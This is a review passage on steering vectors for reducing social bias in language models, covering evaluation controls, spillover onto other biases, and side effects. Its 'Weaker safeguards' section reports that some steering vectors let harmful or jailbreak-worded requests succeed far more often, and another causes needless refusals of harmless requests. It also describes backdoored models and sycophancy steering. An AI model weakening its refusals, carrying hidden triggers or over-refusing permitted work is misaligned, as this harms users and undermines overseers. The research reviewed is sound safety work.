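The easiest check is to report the effect on every input, or at least the share that moved the wrong way. For bias, it helps to break this share down by social group. If the results for 10% of applicants move the wrong way and most of those applicants are disabled, the edit has created a new disparity that doesn't show up in the average. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) also recommends publishing examples of failures.

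Vectors should be tested on the behaviour that matters rather than on a convenient substitute. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors while four models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks, and found that largely separate directions controlled the two. A vector that makes a model describe itself as fair may likewise do little to make its hiring decisions fairer.

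Random vectors of the same length show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. In *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), adding a certain direction made models write more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", removing it made them write fewer, and a random direction of the same size did little. One random vector is not enough, because its effect can be unusually large or small. If the real vector were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random vectors. For projection removal, the random controls should change the activations by the same amount as the real vector, not just have the same length.

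A new prompt format is a harder test than new questions in the old format. The race subspace, for example, failed on a bulleted list. Formatting that users don't see can also matter. Chat models normally receive each message inside a template that marks who is speaking, and Maczan found that this template alone made eight models use more disclaimers and fewer phrases like "I feel". A vector that works on bare text should therefore also be tested with the template and with the longer instructions that a real employer or lender would use.

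Finally, a claim about language models in general needs results from several model families and sizes. Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest choosing the layer and strength separately for each model, on questions that are not in the final test. If researchers use the same setting for every model, they could miss a vector that works at other settings. If they pick the best of 2,000 settings on the test questions themselves, a useless vector could score well by chance.

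## Side effects on other biases, knowledge and safety

A control vector that reliably reduces gender bias may also change a model's answers about age, its factual accuracy and which requests it refuses. Researchers see these side effects only if they test for them. A change in another kind of bias is called spillover.

### Features that moved the wrong bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such effects in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from millions of sparse autoencoder features, and steered with each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured knowledge with MMLU and a set of biomedical questions, and bias with BBQ and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

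For all 29 features, the model kept most of its MMLU accuracy at strengths between −5 and 5 and lost it quickly outside that range. The researchers were surprised that all the features shared the same range. The range is specific to this model and this way of scaling features.

Even within the safe range, a feature's label did not reliably predict its effects. For a feature active in text that discusses gender bias, raising the strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic points out that the labels describe the text in which a feature is active, and that adding the feature may not have a matching effect on the output.

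The most promising features were "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance", which both tended to lower BBQ bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the second feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%. This feature maintained the model's accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality feature lowered it slightly. More frequent "unknown" answers could explain part of the drops in both bias and accuracy.

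The measurements were also noisy, because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. The 29 features and nine BBQ categories gave 261 combinations, and a large change could appear in any of them by chance. In a small additional test, prompts also had side effects, comparable to those of steering with features.

### Race features in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for race features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and trained a probe on the feature strengths to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

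In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American identity. It was also active on words about cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. To test whether it affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models judged whether each of 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason. These effects are probably larger than ordinary prompts would produce, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "Yes" answers it gave.

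They then tried to reduce bias by setting the feature for Black identity to zero. In the first test, the models generated fictional patients with a given condition, and the prompt included an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No edit | Prompt | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
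| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2 2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2 9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Removing one feature worked much better than the prompt here, but it stopped helping when the models had to judge detailed cases. In three tests, the models read a real patient's notes and decided whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In two others, they decided whether to give a patient pain medication, in cases where everyone should receive it. Each case appeared twice, once describing the patient as African American and once as white.

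Before any edit, changing the patient's race shifted the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" by 0.15 to 0.51. The largest shift, for uterine fibroids, would raise a 50% probability of "Yes" to 62%. Setting seven or nine race-related features to zero reduced the shift by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and did not change it in the other three tests. Repeating the edit at five layers was no better. A prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the shift in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the test on cocaine abuse.

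Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model's representation of race is more spread out and more mixed with medical concepts when it reads a complex case. Their main feature already shows some of this mixing, since it activates on preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients. Removing many more features could therefore remove medical information that a doctor needs. Another possible explanation is that sparse autoencoder features are the wrong tool. Karvonen and Marks closed race gaps in hiring, including in a larger Gemma-2 model, by editing a difference-in-means direction at every layer. Testing that edit on the clinical cases would help distinguish between the two explanations.

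### Reducing one stereotype and checking the others

Chand and colleagues measured spillover more systematically. They used StereoSet, which adds an unrelated continuation, such as "Dogs have funny tails", to each stereotyped and anti-stereotyped pair. It produces three scores:

- The language modelling score is the percentage of items on which the model finds at least one of the two relevant continuations likelier than the unrelated one. Higher is better.
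- The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotyped continuation likelier than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score, called ICAT, is the language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50. The ideal is 100.

For example, a model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an edit lowers these scores to 80 and 55, the combined score is still 80 × 45/50 = 72, even though the model is less biased and worse at recognising a sensible continuation.

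The study applied four techniques to ten models, each time targeting one of four biases (gender, profession, race or religion), for a total of 160 interventions. It then tested every edited model on all four biases, which gave 160 results for targeted biases and 480 for untargeted ones.

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases (about 33 of 160) and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other biases (about 151 of 480). In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing one bias can worsen others. But the first percentage counts only improvements and the second only deteriorations, so a fair comparison would also include how often the targeted score worsened and how often the others improved.

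Much of the harm seems to have had little to do with which bias the edit targeted, and looks more like general damage than one bias turning into another. On average, edits aimed at race lowered the combined score for profession by 3.20 points, about as much as edits aimed at profession did (3.16). The language modelling score also fell in seven of the ten models, usually by more in the smaller ones.

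The techniques also differed in how often they reduced the stereotype score for the bias they targeted:

| Technique | Runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|
| Projection removal at the second-to-last layer | 35% |
| Projection removal at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt | 45% |
| Weight editing (BiasEdit) | 72.5% |

Chand and colleagues call the method in the second row "Activation Patching". An edit that moved scores at random would lower them about half the time, so neither form of projection removal did better than chance. This measure also counts a fall from 50 to 40 as a success, even though it creates a bias in the opposite direction.

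BiasEdit trains small networks to adjust the model's weights until stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations are equally likely. It had an advantage here because its training examples came from StereoSet. Its effects varied the most. It produced the three largest beneficial spillovers, but in one of those runs the language modelling score fell by more than 20%.

The poor results for projection removal may be due more to these particular vectors than to the method. Chand and colleagues computed each direction from final-layer activations, averaged over all tokens, then removed the same direction at earlier layers, where it may not represent the same concept. They found the direction by applying PCA to the differences between pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and standard PCA can miss the direction that such pairs share.

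All ten models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models might be less affected. Religion seemed the most vulnerable to spillover, but StereoSet has only 78 religion items of this type, compared with 976 for race. If an edit changed the model's preference on ten religion items at random, the stereotype score would typically move by about 4 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample may have amplified the effect. They reported no comparison with random directions.

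### Why editing one bias can change another

Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to overlapping representations. Models learn about religion from text that also discusses ethnicity, gender roles and jobs, so the directions for these concepts may not be perpendicular.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so adding the gender vector at a strength of 3 also moves every activation 1.8 units along the race direction.

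Projection removal can create a new bias. Suppose the average activation for Black applicants minus the average for white applicants is (3, 4), and later layers calculate a hiring score by multiplying the first number by −0.4 and the second by 0.3. The racial gap in the score is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. Removing the gender direction, which here is the first coordinate, changes the difference to (0, 4), and the gap becomes 1.2. The two racial effects had cancelled out, and the gender edit removed one of them. If the first multiplier were +0.4, the same edit would have reduced the gap from 2.4 to 1.2. We can therefore infer from the overlap that the edit will affect race, but not whether it will help.

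One response is to take the race component out of the gender vector before using it. Here this gives

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Adding this vector does not move activations along the race direction. But it moves them only 64% as far along the gender direction, so the researcher needs a higher strength to get the same change.

In practice, though, overlap between vectors only weakly predicts spillover. Raj also measured how steering for one behaviour, such as sycophancy, changed the other six. Over 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarity and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation was 0.04. Overlap therefore helped somewhat in predicting the direction of the change, but hardly at all in predicting its size.

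These were not social biases, but there is no obvious reason to expect a closer relationship for race and gender. Hewitt's counterexamples show that a vector can affect later layers in ways that are not apparent from its direction. Using perpendicular vectors is a sensible precaution, but it does not replace measuring the other biases.

### Weaker safeguards

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and steering them for an unrelated purpose can weaken that refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even a vector for writing answers in JSON, a format for structured data, made models refuse fewer harmful requests. A vector for general compliance reduced refusals more.

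*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors represented traits such as openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering usually changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests were worded to get around the model's safeguards, some vectors raised the success rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

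Li and colleagues compared each vector with a refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. In every model except the smallest, the more a vector pointed away from refusal, the more often harmful requests succeeded, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. These correlations are much stronger than Raj's, but each model had only about nine vectors, judging by the reported p-values, and the vectors fell into two clusters. Removing the refusal component from the vectors reduced their effect on safety by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed component.

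The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, the most relevant to bias, pointed partly towards refusal, and adding it made the Qwen models refuse many harmless requests. Subtracting it to reduce this bias could therefore weaken the model's safeguards. The risk depends on how the vector was built. In the early StereoSet experiment on Llama 2, the bias vectors pointed partly away from refusal, so subtracting them would be more likely to cause unnecessary refusals.

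Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured the loss of safety and proposed a remedy. They used three vectors, for self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at a strength of 1, averaged over the vectors and seven test conditions.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
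|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Some results were much worse than the averages. For Llama, the highest success rate for any vector and condition was 4.7% without steering and 51.2% with it. The remedy reduced the rate with steering to 8.3%.

The last column shows the remedy. Instead of assuming that the standard refusal direction is the problem, Li and Kasneci use gradient descent to learn a direction *r* of length one, and then subtract the vector's projection on it:

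new vector = v − (v · r)r

The goal of training is to find a direction whose removal restores the model's refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the vector's intended effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. The new vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on average, depending on the model. False refusals did not rise on ordinary requests, but on harmless requests that sound dangerous they rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector. In one test without the requirements to keep the intended effect and avoid new refusals, false refusals rose by 50 points.

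Li and Kasneci conclude that the vectors contain a separate component that damages safety. That may be true, but their method can also add refusal. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0) and refusal is the direction (0, 1), so the vector has no refusal component. If the learned direction is (0.6, −0.8), subtracting the projection gives (0.64, 0.48), which pushes the model towards refusal. This could explain why both steered Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. The method is still useful if false refusals stay low, but its success doesn't show that the original vector had a separable harmful component.

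### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

*Ghost Hunt* reports steering experiments that Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran in November 2026 on 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Steering with a direction from a probe was no better at switching the backdoors off than steering with random directions. No single steering intervention worked across a whole model family without breaking the model. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

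One reason multiple-choice tests can miss damage from steering is that they usually need only one token, while a written answer may need several hundred, each of which depends on the ones before it. Suppose steering gives every token a 0.5% chance of going badly wrong. A one-letter answer would almost never show the problem, but about 87% of 400-token answers would contain at least one such error (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

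Some tests also compare only the probabilities of the listed options. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 60% and the other three letters 10% each. If an edit divides all four by 100, the model's answer is still scored as correct because the correct letter is still the most likely of the four, even though more than 99% of the probability now goes to tokens that don't answer the question. Sampling answers, as Anthropic did, would catch this failure, but not damage that appears only in longer text.

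Raj found such damage even when he limited losses on multiple-choice tests to 3 points. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by an average of 6.6%, and stronger edits generally raised it more. He also asked the models for written answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, comparing steering in both directions with no steering. In 12 of the 288 comparisons, all with Llama 3.1, at least one answer had not finished after 4,096 tokens.

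The intended effect did not always carry over to writing either. Another language model rated the finished answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour in question:

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | No steering | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering increased and decreased sycophancy as intended, but steering against hallucination (made-up information) slightly increased hallucination. Similarly, a vector could make a model choose fairer options on BBQ but have a different effect on the reference letters it writes.

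A more direct check is to compare the steered model's written answers with its own unsteered ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses this comparison alongside MMLU, and treats a win rate below 50% as a sign of damage. Multiple-choice tests are still useful because they sometimes reveal a large loss. In Llama-3.3-70B, one method of steering towards honesty lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. The method misclassified neutral text as dishonest and steered it too. When used to steer towards compassion, the same method largely preserved the model's abilities.
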